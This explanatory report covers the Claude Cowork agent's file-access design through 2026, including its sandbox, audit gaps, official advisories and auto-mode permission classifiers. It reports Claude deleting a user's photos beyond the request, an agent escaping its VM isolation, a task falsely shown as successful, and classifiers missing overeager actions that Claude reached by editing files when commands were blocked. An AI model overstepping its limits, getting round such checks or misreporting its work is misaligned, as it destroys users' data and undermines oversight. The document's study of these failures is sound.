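| Trash | No; the command bypassed it | No; a replaced file does not go there |
| Time Machine or another backup | Yes, if it had run since the last photos arrived | Yes, under the old name, if it had run before the renaming |
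| iCloud's 30-day retention | Yes; this is what saved them | Uncertain; it may depend on whether iCloud records the lease as deleted |
| Version history | No; the versions go with the file, and untouched camera photos have none | Very unlikely; an unedited scan has no earlier versions |
| Disk recovery programs | Davidov tried them and they found nothing | Unlikely |
| Working on a copy | Yes | Yes, if the user keeps the original until they notice |

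Davidov's experience shows why synchronising files is different from backing them up. A synchronising service keeps every copy the same, so when Claude deleted the photos from the Mac, iCloud deleted them online too. They survived only because Apple separately keeps deleted files for a month. If the deletion took place on 7 February, that month ended around 9 March.

He had plenty of time because Claude told him at once. The message in the screenshot began, "I need to stop and be honest with you about something important." Otherwise, the family might have discovered the loss only when someone next wanted to look at the wedding pictures. With the lease, if Claude did not notice the clash, it would report that it had renamed 300 files successfully. The user might find out a year later in a dispute with the landlord, when 30 days of retention would be of no use. Time Machine keeps weekly backups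 for as long as the disk has room, so it might still have the scan, but the user would have to work out that the lease was once called "scan0041.pdf".

Disk recovery programs used to find deleted data fairly often. Recent Macs have solid-state drives, which usually clear freed space soon after a deletion, so most people should expect the failure Davidov described.

A backup would have saved both the photos and the lease with the least effort, because the user sets it up once and does not need to foresee what Claude will do. Working on a copy takes effort each time, but it lets the user compare the result with the original. Renaming should never change the number of files in a folder, so if a copy of 300 scans contains 299 afterward, one is missing. Users who delete the original as soon as the copy looks tidy lose this protection.

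Zilliz recommends adding rules to the request itself, such as telling Claude never to overwrite originals and to move unwanted files into a quarantine folder, where the user can recover them. It also suggests asking for a list of proposed deletions, with reasons, before Claude deletes anything. A similar list of old and new names would have shown "2025-03-03.pdf" twice. These rules are easy to add and probably prevent many accidents, but they depend on Claude following them. Claude could also break "do not delete anything" unintentionally, if it thought that removing an empty folder did not count.

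Davidov drew a stricter conclusion, telling his readers not to let Cowork into their "actual file system" or near anything "hard to repair". That is good advice for a folder with no backup, but it would be excessive for someone with copies on a second disk, who could have restored the photos that evening without calling Apple.

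## How the folder boundary was changed, and which institutions advised caution

The first version of Cowork was unusable when its virtual machine (VM) failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop out of the VM and onto the user's computer. Only the commands and code that Claude writes still run inside the VM.

Anthropic described the move in May 2026 without giving its date. Customers did not all switch at once, so for a while two companies could be using the same product with different folder boundaries. In an early copy of its architecture page, Anthropic told organisations that had joined during the research preview that they were still on the old design and that it would email their administrators before the switch.

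If the VM fails now, Claude can still answer, edit files and use the web, but commands return the message "workspace unavailable". Anthropic describes no fallback for running commands directly on the Mac. Cowork is therefore still stricter than Claude Code is by default when its sandbox fails to start.

Anthropic also moved local MCP servers out of the VM. These are small programs on the user's computer that link Claude to other software, such as a database. Inside the VM they were hard to audit and tended to break when the VM was updated, and some had to run directly on the computer to reach the software they served. Anthropic now treats them like any other software the user installs. The folder boundary presumably does not apply to them, so a local server for a photo library could reach the library even if the user never connected its folder.

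### One edit and one command

Suppose a user connects a folder called "Letters" and asks Claude to correct a client's name in one letter and then convert all thirty letters to PDF. Claude can correct the name with its file-editing tool. The conversion needs another program, so Claude writes a command to run it.

The edit goes like this:

1. The model writes a request that names the file and the text to change.
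2. The main loop receives the request on the Mac, and the app's permission rules check whether the file is in a connected folder.
3. If it is, the app changes the file directly on the disk. The VM takes no part.

The command takes a longer route:

1. The model writes the command, and the main loop passes it to the VM.
2. Linux runs it there. "Letters" is mounted in the VM, so the command can open the letters and save the PDFs beside them.
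3. The main loop collects the output and adds it to the model's input.

Claude's commands and edits both change real files in the connected folder, but they are confined to it in different ways. If Claude mistakenly names a file in Documents, which the user has not connected, a command normally fails because Linux finds no such file. With an edit, the file does exist on the Mac, so Anthropic's permission rules have to block the request.

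### How much security the move cost

Anthropic wrote that the change had "minimal security impact", because the VM still controls which files and network addresses Claude's code can reach.

That is right about commands, which are harder to contain than edits. A command can start other programs, and a script's name may not reveal what it does. An editing tool does one thing to one named file, so the check on it can be fairly simple. The move may even have helped in one respect, since malicious code inside the VM can no longer tamper directly with the main loop.

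But Anthropic's reason covers only code, not Claude's own reading and writing of files, which the VM used to contain and no longer does. Anthropic counts it as a strength of the first version that no process outside the VM could grant an exception. Cowork now has a process outside the VM that acts on the model's requests. Anthropic does not say that this process can run commands outside the VM, but the process controls which files Claude may edit, and it relies on rules that Anthropic wrote itself. Anthropic concluded from the January data leak that home-made components fail before widely used ones.

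Mishandling symbolic links is one kind of mistake that now matters more. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another place on the disk, and a program that opens the link gets whatever is there. Suppose "Letters" contains a link called "Old letters" that leads to a folder in Documents. If the app checks the location as written, it approves access because the link is inside "Letters". The operating system then follows the link and opens a file that the user never connected. Anthropic points out that the app has to follow the link first and check where it leads. This can go wrong without an attacker, because people make such links for convenience and forget about them.

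A link to Documents would normally fail in the VM, because Documents is not mounted there. Anthropic became responsible for getting this check right when it moved file edits onto the Mac.

It has published no test results to support the word "minimal". The word seems fair for Claude's ordinary mistakes, since the app should refuse a wrong location much as the VM did. An attacker who found a gap in the permission rules might gain access to much more than the connected folder.

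The claim also assumes that the VM isolates the agent. Accomplish AI's July 2026 report that an agent could defeat this isolation suggests otherwise. According to *Claude Cowork pouvait fouiller tout votre Mac* (Bada, 2026), the agent could do so without a single permission prompt. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Anthropic "partially mitigated the issue".

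### Three settings for a folder

Of the three settings that Anthropic offers for a folder, read-only suits an archive of contracts that Claude only needs to consult, while read-write without deletion suits a folder where Claude should write but has no reason to remove anything. The names of the settings leave some cases open:

| Operation | Read-only | Read-write | Read-write without deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
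| Reading a file | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Creating or editing a file | No | Yes | Yes |
| Renaming or moving a file | No | Yes | Not documented |
| Replacing a file with another of the same name | No | Yes | Not documented |
| Deleting a file | No | Yes, after a prompt | No |

The gaps matter because moving a file removes its name from the old location. If the no-deletion setting treats that as deletion, Claude cannot sort a folder. If it allows every move, one scan can still overwrite another, as the dentist's bill overwrote the lease. The sensible rule would be to allow a move unless the new name is taken, but Anthropic does not say which rule it chose. Under any of these rules, the setting should have stopped the command that removed the photos in a case like Davidov's, regardless of how Claude had interpreted the folder.

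Since the split, Cowork also has to apply each setting twice. Anthropic calls these settings "file-mount modes", which suggests that they govern how the VM accesses the folder. Claude's own edits do not pass through the VM, so the app must enforce the same limit in its permission rules. A user who makes a folder read-only will expect the limit to apply to both the VM and Claude's own edits.

Company administrators can control access with a list of the locations that Cowork may mount. They distribute the list through mobile device management (MDM), the software employers use to configure staff computers. A law firm, for example, could permit a folder for drafts and keep client files off the list. However, a link in the permitted folder could lead to a forbidden one.

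An administrator could easily miss this option. Anthropic lists two MDM settings for Cowork on its architecture page, one that turns off local MCP servers and one that turns off desktop extensions, but does not mention the list of folders. It also introduces the three settings without explaining whether personal subscribers can choose among them. Those users have no administrator to set limits, so they would probably gain the most from a read-only option.

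### What employers could see

Employers' security software (endpoint detection and response, or EDR) could not monitor activity inside the VM, which appeared to it as a single process. Since the split, Claude's own edits take place on the Mac, where EDR software can presumably detect the Claude app making them. Commands stayed hidden from EDR software, and a single command can delete a folder of photos.

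Companies could not rely on Anthropic's records either. Anthropic acknowledged that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, which record what people do in an organisation's account; in the Compliance API, through which a company's own software retrieves records of how its staff use Claude; or in data exports. If an employee's client list disappeared, the company could not get a record from Anthropic of what Claude had done, and the conversation was stored only on the employee's computer.

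The Cloud Security Alliance noted that this gap existed on every plan, including the most expensive, and advised companies that handle medical or payment card data not to use Cowork without additional tools. Companies could still stream a log of events to their monitoring systems in OpenTelemetry, a standard format. According to the Alliance, this log left out the user's prompts and the names of the tools Claude used by default, so companies could see that Claude had been active but not what it had done.

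Anthropic has since closed much of the gap, as Anthropic's current page for Team and Enterprise plans shows:

| | Early 2026 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance API | No Cowork activity | Includes Cowork sessions |
| Audit logs | No Cowork activity | No statement that this has changed |
| EDR software inside the VM | Impossible | Possible on macOS and Windows, in beta |
| Conversations stored on staff computers | Out of administrators' reach | Enterprise administrators can retrieve but not delete them |
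| Who may use Cowork | One switch for the whole organisation | Enterprise plans can also enable it by team |

Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, in a version that mentions 6 October 2026, still says that companies' security software cannot see into the VM, but the page for Team and Enterprise plans says that administrators can run their EDR sensor inside it. The overview is probably out of date, but a company should test the sensor before relying on it. The sensor works only when Cowork runs on the employee's own computer, and Anthropic has since moved much of Cowork's work to its servers.

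The event log can now include tool calls, file access and the user's approval decisions. Anthropic still warns that the log does not replace audit logging for compliance. Companies that need a formal audit trail have better evidence than they did in January, though perhaps not in the form their auditors require.

American health care providers must follow HIPAA, the law that protects patients' medical data, and need a contract with any supplier that handles such data for them. Anthropic's contract can now cover Cowork in the desktop app if the organisation first applies a special configuration. The Compliance API then returns at most the last 30 days of sessions recorded on staff computers. A hospital that discovers in June that a file went missing in April may find no record of the session, unless it saved the records itself.

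Network limits are harder to interpret. Anthropic says in its architecture overview that the app applies an organisation's network settings to the main loop, which fetches web pages, but says on its page for Team and Enterprise plans that those settings do not apply to fetching pages or searching the web. An administrator who wants to be sure can turn web search off.

### The French bulletin of 13 April 2026

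On 9 April 2026 Anthropic ended Cowork's research preview. Four days later, in bulletin CERTFR-2026-ACT-016, CERT-FR advised against using Cowork. CERT-FR is the French government's centre for responding to cyber incidents and is part of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

*Ton agent IA a les clés de ta maison* (2026), an article on the French Mac security website MacSouverain, reports that CERT-FR said the use of autonomous personal assistants on workstations "doit être proscrit" (must be prohibited). But the advice applied "en l'état" (as things stood) and only "tant que le produit n'est pas stabilisé et éprouvé" (until the product is stable and proven). MacSouverain reads it as a dated opinion and complains that people have since shortened it to "ANSSI said no".

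That reading seems right. The code "ACT" marks CERT-FR's *Bulletins d'actualité*, news bulletins that came out about once a week in the summer of 2025. These bulletins warn and advise, so a permanent ban would be unusual in one. But a French company whose security staff follow ANSSI's advice would still have had good reason to block Cowork that spring.

CERT-FR's bulletin also named only two products, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw, another autonomous assistant. It did not mention Claude Code or Cursor, a similar tool for programmers, and it did not single out the Mac. MacSouverain argues that the same conditions should apply to Claude Code, because it has the same access to the user's files, terminal and network. With its sandbox off, Claude Code is more exposed than Cowork. CERT-FR may have left it out because the bulletin dealt with personal assistants, or because programmers are better placed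 to judge what an agent proposes.

CERT-FR recommended three precautions, which Cowork meets only in part. The first is least privilege, which means giving a program no more access than its job requires. Cowork allows this if the user connects a small folder. The second is a sandbox, which Cowork has. The third is human approval before any action on the system, but Cowork is designed to require approval only for some actions. Claude asks before permanently deleting files, for example, but can rename a hundred files without asking about each one. Asking before every action would produce a stream of prompts that people stop reading.

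MacSouverain does not quote any criteria for when a product counts as stable and proven. In October 2026 it still described CERT-FR's advice in the present tense. The July 2026 reports about the VM suggest CERT-FR had reason to advise waiting.

### Two universities, six months apart

In February 2026 Syracuse University, in New York State, had Cowork switched off for everyone in its organisation. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, which explains the decision to staff and students, calls the lack of an audit trail the university's "most critical concern", because without one it could not investigate an incident or show that it had met its legal obligations. The university also noted that Claude could permanently delete files, that users might connect a folder of student records without realising how much access they were giving, and that Cowork had already deleted files by accident elsewhere.

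The alternatives to Cowork that Syracuse University offered confirm that it put auditing ahead of preventing file loss. One was Claude Code, which the university offered because its audit arrangements covered that tool. Claude Code can also delete files, and it can reach more of the computer than Cowork could. Switching to it would therefore make little sense for an individual worried about losing photographs, but the university had to account for what happened to its data.

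Several of Syracuse's objections have since weakened, though the danger of connecting the wrong folder has hardly changed. Cowork is no longer a preview, the Compliance API includes it, and an Enterprise customer can enable it for one department at a time. Administrators can also manage plugins centrally, which the university had complained they could not do.

Dartmouth, a university in New Hampshire, instead lets people use Cowork. Its *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, published in August 2026, largely repeats Anthropic's own precautions. It also tells users to manually approve actions that would be hard to undo, to start with harmless scheduled tasks, such as a summary, and to check the result after each run.

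All of these precautions depend on people remembering them while they work. Dartmouth adds one that Anthropic could not supply by asking staff to check how sensitive a folder's data is and, where appropriate, to consult their managers and the data's owner before connecting it. People who gave interviews, for example, may object to a risk to the transcripts that the researcher might accept. These steps also happen before Claude has seen any of the files, so a colleague can still stop the folder from being connected.

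## File access from the cloud and control of the screen, October 2026

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic moved new Cowork tasks on its individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra) from the user's computer to its own servers. Connected folders stay on the computer, and Claude reaches them over the internet through the Claude desktop app.

The move had begun in July, when Anthropic brought Cowork to the web and to phones. TechRadar's *Claude Cowork expands to mobile and web* reported that sessions would run in the cloud by default, but that Anthropic still supported local ones. Users could keep sessions local by choosing "Only on your computer" in the settings. In October Anthropic removed that option, and its *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* tells users that they can't switch back.

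### Who still has a choice

Tasks that users had already started on their computers stay there until they are finished. Anthropic wrote in an earlier copy of its help page that older scheduled tasks, which repeat at set times, would keep running on the computer. In a newer copy, *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork*, it says instead that they move to the cloud automatically.

The October deadline did not apply to organisations:

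| Plan | Where new tasks run | Who can change this |
|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max, Ultra | Cloud | Nobody |
| Team | Cloud by default | The organisation's owner can turn cloud sessions off |
| Enterprise | The employee's computer by default | The owner can turn cloud sessions on and grant them to chosen groups |
| Enterprise with the HIPAA configuration | The employee's computer | Nobody, while the configuration applies |

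A company may still lose the option to run tasks locally if it turns on the merged version of chat and Cowork. *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud* states that people with this version cannot run tasks locally. Anthropic made it generally available to Enterprise customers on 23 October, according to *Claude Cowork and chat come together for Enterprise* (2026). An administrator who wants to keep files on staff computers should check this restriction before turning on the merged version.

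### One spreadsheet in a cloud task

Suppose a bookkeeper has connected a folder called "Clients" on her laptop. She asks Claude to find and correct an error in "budget.xlsx".

1. Anthropic's servers create a sandbox for this session. The main loop and any code that Claude writes both run there.
2. Claude requests the spreadsheet. The request goes to the desktop app on her laptop, which checks that the file is in a connected folder and that she has permitted the operation.
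3. The app sends a copy of that one file to Anthropic's servers, where Claude opens it and finds the error.
4. Claude sends the correction back through the app, which checks her permissions again and changes the file in "Clients".

The spreadsheet on her laptop is now different, just as it would have been in January. Several other traces of the task remain for different lengths of time:

| Data | Location | How long it lasts |
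|---|---|---|
| The copy that Claude fetched | Anthropic's servers | Until she deletes the session |
| Files that Claude delivers to her | Her Claude account | Saved after the session |
| Claude's other working files | The sandbox | Until the session ends |

When a user deletes a session, it disappears from their history at once and from Anthropic's back-end systems within 30 days. Cornelißen (2026), in *Cowork nur noch in der Cloud*, an article on the German website KIberblick, notes that Anthropic's general rules allow it to keep material for up to two years if its automated safety checks flag it, and de-identified data for up to five years if the user has agreed to help improve the models. Anthropic does not expressly say whether the fetched copies count as conversation data for retention purposes, and Cornelißen advises readers to assume that they do.

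If she closes the laptop, Claude keeps working but can no longer open or change anything in "Clients". A long job could presumably stop halfway, with 150 of 300 files renamed. Adam Argaman, founder of the software company Outloop, had a related problem in September. The Taiwanese site yam News reported that one of his company's recurring tasks, which relied on a folder and tools on a Mac, showed as successful although the file it should have produced was missing.

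The Claude model has always run on Anthropic's servers, so any text it read left the computer even in January. But the local virtual machine could process data that the model never read. If the bookkeeper had a list of 10,000 customers, Claude could read the first five rows and write a program to sort the whole list, and the virtual machine would run it on her laptop. The other 9,995 rows could stay on the laptop, whereas now the whole list goes to Anthropic.

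### Which risks fell

Code that Claude writes no longer runs on the user's machine. In July, Accomplish AI's researchers broke out of the local VM. An agent that broke out of the cloud sandbox would reach Anthropic's infrastructure instead of the user's Mac. The cloud sandbox also cannot reach the user's home or company network.

Anthropic improved the network controls too. After PromptArmor's demonstration, Anthropic had put a proxy inside the VM. In the cloud, the proxy sits outside the sandbox, and Anthropic writes that the sandbox cannot reconfigure or bypass it. Login details for connectors never enter the sandbox.

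Cloud sessions may also make some accidents less likely. Davidov lost his wife's photos because a script ran a deletion command on the real folder. In a cloud session, the same command would presumably delete only the copies in the sandbox, because Claude has to go through the desktop app to change the originals. Anthropic still warns that Claude can permanently delete files in connected folders, so the app evidently lets it do so.

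The folder limit is now less strongly enforced. When commands ran in the local VM, Linux kept them to the mounted folders. In a cloud session, the desktop app's permission checks decide which files Claude can reach. A mistake in those checks could expose the rest of the disk.

Running Cowork in the cloud offers little protection against misread requests and prompt injections. Anthropic acknowledges in its safety guide that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but does not limit what Claude reads or does.

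A user can now direct a session that began on her laptop from her phone or any web browser, as long as the desktop app is open. Someone who broke into her Claude account could presumably do the same and have Claude open her files. Organisations can require a registered device and a recent sign-in for cloud sessions, which would make this harder.

### Why Anthropic moved Cowork, and what critics said

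The day before the change took effect, *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduced a post in which Rieseberg explained it. He wrote that people disliked the local VM's effect on disk space, battery and performance, and that they disliked having the work stop when they closed their laptops.

mystcb's *Anthropic Cowork feature creates 10GB VM bundle on macOS without warning*, a Hacker News discussion, drew 191 votes within two hours. One commenter wrote that all the VM did was "limit functionality, add extra space and cause lag", but it also kept Claude out of the user's other folders.

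These are good reasons to offer the cloud and even to make it the default, but they don't explain why Anthropic took the choice away from people willing to put up with a slower laptop. The expense of maintaining two versions of Cowork may have been part of the reason, but Rieseberg doesn't mention it in the passage Willison quotes.

Local processing had been part of Cowork's appeal. Anthropic's early tutorial told users that sessions "stay on your device", and TechRadar's *Claude's latest upgrade is the AI breakthrough I've been waiting for* expressed hope that Cowork would inspire assistants that were "local-first by default". When the local option disappeared, Legouge (2026), in *Cowork, l'agent de Claude quitte votre PC*, presented the change to French readers as a trade of local processing for an agent that works while the computer is off.

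Cornelißen, who was more critical, considers the change convenient for most people and the new sandbox decently built, but argues that security and data protection are separate questions. European law requires a business to have a contract with any company that processes personal data on its behalf. Anthropic offers one with its Team and Enterprise plans but not with Pro or Max. Self-employed people on Pro or Max could previously limit the problem by keeping tasks on their own computers. Cornelißen now advises them to remove customer lists, job applications and similar files from connected folders, or to move to a business plan.

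How much this matters depends on whose data is in the folder. Someone sorting holiday photos loses little, since Claude already had to send Anthropic any picture it looked at. The change is serious for a therapist with patient notes, though Anthropic had advised against connecting such files from the start.

Anthropic directs people who want to run tasks locally to Claude Code in its desktop app, and lets them transfer unfinished Cowork tasks. Claude Code keeps the folders and history on the computer, although anything Claude reads is still sent to the model. Claude Code is an odd recommendation for people who chose Cowork because they are not programmers. Those who switch also lose Cowork's automatic isolation, because Claude Code's sandbox is off by default.

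### Computer use as a second route to files

Besides connected folders, Claude can reach a user's files through computer use, in which it takes screenshots and then clicks and types in the user's apps. Anthropic added this to Cowork and Claude Code on 23 March 2026, ten weeks after Cowork's launch, and announced it in *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026). It was a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers. The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026) dates the Windows version to 3 April. Computer use is still in beta on Team and Enterprise plans, where an owner has to turn it on.

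According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, then tries a browser, and controls other apps through the screen only if neither works.

When Claude controls the screen, the user approves apps, whereas in the rest of Cowork she approves folders. Suppose the bookkeeper has connected only "Clients", and she approves an accounting program that Claude needs and that has no connector. Claude can then use the program's "Open" menu to reach any folder where the program can open files, including ones she never connected. Approving a file manager such as the Mac's Finder would give Claude access to nearly everything she can see herself. For Claude Code, Anthropic documents a warning that appears before the user approves an app with this kind of access, but it describes no such warning in its guide to computer use in Cowork.

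Anthropic says in its safety guide that when Claude controls the screen, it can open, change or delete files outside the connected folders, and that deletion protection does not apply. There is also no sandbox between Claude and the apps. The main remaining safeguards are approval for each app, a list of blocked apps, a scan for prompt injections and Claude's training. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid changing or deleting files this way, but says it may occasionally do so anyway.

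This access is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's January promise that Claude could not read or edit anything without the user's explicit permission. The promise still holds for anyone who leaves computer use off. For everyone else it holds only in a limited sense, because a person who approves a word processor has agreed to let Claude use the program but has probably not thought about the ten years of letters it can open.

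Mistakes Claude makes while controlling the screen may be easier to undo than mistakes it makes when running commands, because Finder has a Trash and apps may save earlier versions of files. But Claude could empty the Trash, and not every app saves earlier versions.

On recent versions of macOS, Claude works in background windows by default so that the user can do other work, which means the user may not see what Claude is doing. Prompt injections also succeeded far more often against Opus 4.6 when it controlled a screen than when it was programming. Anthropic advises users to block sensitive apps, close files they want to keep private and start with simple tasks.

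### Scheduled tasks and absent users

Anthropic introduced scheduled tasks in Cowork on 25 February 2026. The user writes the instructions once, and Claude carries them out every hour, day or week. Since the move to the cloud, a task that needs only connectors or files in the user's Claude account can run while the computer is off. If the user picks a folder on the computer, the task runs only when the computer is awake and the desktop app is open. This gives some protection, but the user may not be watching Claude while the task runs.

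The risk of losing a file grows when a task is repeated. Suppose each weekly clean-up of a Downloads folder has a hypothetical 0.5% chance of deleting a file the user wanted. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.995⁵², or about 23%. A user who checks the folder every three months may not discover the loss until after iCloud's 30-day recovery period has ended.

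The folder's contents also change between runs. The user may have looked through the folder before setting up the task, but Claude will read whatever has arrived since, including files from strangers. Cornelißen points out that a weekly report based on a local folder now sends files to the cloud every week.

Anthropic's advice is sensible:

- Begin with low-risk tasks, such as summaries.
- Don't schedule anything that touches sensitive files or is hard to undo.
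- Check the results after every run.
- Pause or delete tasks that are no longer needed.

Yet Anthropic's list of common uses for scheduled tasks includes having Claude periodically "sort, clean up, or process files" in a folder. Cleaning up can be very hard to undo, as Davidov found. Saving a weekly summary as a new file would fit the advice much better.

Claude Code keeps unattended work further from local files than Cowork, which lets a scheduled cloud session change the user's original files. Claude Code's cloud tasks run without permission prompts, but they get a fresh copy of the project and have no access to the programmer's own files. A programmer who wants a scheduled task to work on those files can run it on their own machine and configure its permission prompts.

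A prompt is also of little use if nobody is there to answer it. When a scheduled task tries to use a connector tool that the user has set to "Always ask", Claude may wait for an answer or finish without the tool. Anthropic does not say whether Claude handles requests to delete files the same way.

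## How Cowork and Claude Code ask for permission at the end of 2026

In auto mode, an AI model makes most of the permission decisions that a person would otherwise make by answering prompts. It reviews what Claude is about to do and either lets the action run or blocks it. During 2026, Anthropic brought auto mode to both Claude Code and Cowork and made it the usual default.

### From preview to default

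Auto mode began in Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced it on 24 March as a research preview for the Team plan and said Enterprise and API customers would get it within days. It became generally available on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another default.

Anthropic at first left Enterprise customers in Manual mode so their administrators had time to review the change. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code then made auto mode the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic does not date that version, though in August it planned to make the change within about a month.

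Cowork followed in the autumn. Anthropic does not give the date on which it first offered Auto there, but on 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise plans are still an exception in Cowork, though no longer in Claude Code:

| Plan | Claude Code (terminal and VS Code editor) | Cowork |
|---|---|---|
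| Pro, Max, Ultra, Team | Auto | Auto, in stages since late October |
| Enterprise | Auto, from version 2.1.283 | Manual, except in the Chrome side panel |
| Enterprise with the HIPAA configuration | Manual | Manual |

These are only defaults. Cowork users who last chose Manual keep it in new conversations, and administrators of Team and Enterprise plans can remove Auto from the menu. Anthropic has promised to email Enterprise administrators before it changes their default.

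### How the check works

In Claude Code, each action in auto mode goes through a fixed order of steps, which Anthropic documents in detail:

1. The user's own allow, ask and deny rules come first. Claude Code suspends very broad allow rules, such as one for every Python program, because they would let commands skip the check.
2. Actions that only read, and edits that Claude makes with its file tools inside the project folder, mostly run without review.
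3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to allow the action. This includes most shell commands.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and often classifies the action as harmless. Most actions pass the fast filter, so the slower stage adds little delay overall.

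In the original design, the classifier's input contained the user's messages and Claude's actions, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of files Claude had opened. Anthropic left out the explanations so that they could not lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the file contents because they might contain a prompt injection. A separate scan checks what Claude reads for injections.

This protects the classifier from manipulation, but it also hides relevant facts. If Claude lists a folder, finds a subfolder of photographs and then issues a command to delete it, the classifier receives the command without the listing. Claude Code partly compensates by running a Git command before certain deletions and telling the classifier whether the project contains unsaved work. That does not help with an ordinary folder of photographs outside a Git project. Anthropic now also runs many of these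 checks on its own servers, but it documents the restricted input only for the checks that Claude Code sends itself.

Anthropic gives less detail about Cowork's check. It says Claude reviews each action and blocks any it considers unsafe, then tries another approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, Cowork goes back to asking for permission. A connector tool that the user has set to "Always allow" skips the check, unless the connector marks the tool as destructive.

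It is less clear how far the check covers files. Anthropic writes that the check reviews "each action", but its list of what Auto applies to includes connectors, plugins, browsers and "some Cowork actions like fetching websites". The list does not include editing, moving or renaming files in a connected folder.

### Anthropic's original tests

Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on three sets of actions, according to its report on how it built the feature. The first set had 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second had 52 real cases in which Claude had been overeager, meaning it went beyond what the user had asked for. The third had 1,000 artificial attempts, many of them disguised, to send data to outsiders.

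| Test set | What the rate measures | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 overeager actions | Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 attempts to send data out | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Anthropic rounded the same results when it explained its containment methods in May 2026. It said auto mode caught about 83% of overeager actions and blocked about 0.4% of harmless commands.

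Suppose Claude takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are overeager. The check would catch about 8.3 of the 10 and miss about 1.7. It would also block 0.4% of the 990 harmless actions, or about 4, so about two thirds of its blocks would be justified.

The fast filter alone would miss only about 0.7 overeager actions but block about 84 harmless ones. Anthropic accepted more misses to avoid this, because people would soon turn off a tool that needlessly stopped Claude 84 times.

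If overeager actions were rarer, at one in 1,000, the check would still block about 4 harmless actions per 1,000 but catch only 0.83 overeager ones on average, so about five in six blocks would be false alarms. A user who gets used to false alarms may start to override every block.

The 17% is also a rough figure, because it is based on only 52 cases, 9 of them misses. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The employees were also using Claude Code at a software company, so few of them would have been doing tasks like sorting scanned invoices.

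In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked Claude to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

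Anthropic said auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off every prompt, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every prompt carefully.

### Do people do better?

Anthropic's August 2026 study suggests that few people are that careful. Its paid testers refused only 13.6% of 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. It allowed 6 that testers had refused.

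That gap is too large to explain away easily, even though the testers were not risking their own files. But the commands were plainly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. A user may know that a folder called "old" holds the only copies of her wedding photographs, and no classifier can get that information from a command.

Anthropic also compared manually approved and auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence, because people chose their own mode and may choose auto mode for different kinds of work.

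Many users were already letting commands run without review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that option or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Auto mode adds a check for these users, who previously had little or none.

### Tests by outsiders

Two organisations tested auto mode for Anthropic. One of them, the British AI safety company Apollo Research, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from memorising examples.

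Trajectory Labs tried 720 prompt injections against each of three recent Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. Only 0.09% succeeded against the same models with no approval checks, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. Willison, who had predicted a security disaster involving programming agents in 2026, wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

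Researchers independent of Anthropic found much higher error rates in tests they designed to be difficult. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode with 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left open how much Claude should change. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far.

This was partly because the classifier never received many of the actions. Of the 253 changes Claude made in the test, 93 were edits inside the project folder, which run without review. Even among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive actions and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

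Auto mode did worst on clean-up tasks, where it missed 92.9%. When the usual command was unavailable, Claude often got the same result by editing a file directly, and no check applied to the edit. Anthropic doesn't check such edits because programmers can review them with version control, but a person with a folder of letters rarely has version control.

Ji and colleagues point out that their result does not contradict the 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests. They also ran the test in spring, and Anthropic has since added rules and moved the default classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5. Still, many Cowork users type vague requests to clean things up.

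In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) tested a different weakness. A command can start a program whose effects do not appear in the command's text. In one example, a user asks Claude to clear out a project's temporary files and rebuild the project. The same command deletes only temporary files in one project but the source code in another, depending on instructions stored in a separate file. A classifier that judges only the command's text has to give the same answer in both cases.

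They compared auto mode with having no approval step:

| Test | Tasks | Harm without approval | Harm in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| SABER, ordinary requests with a hidden danger | 682 | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| YoloFS-Ext, tools that secretly delete or overwrite files | 102 | 71.6% | 62.7% |

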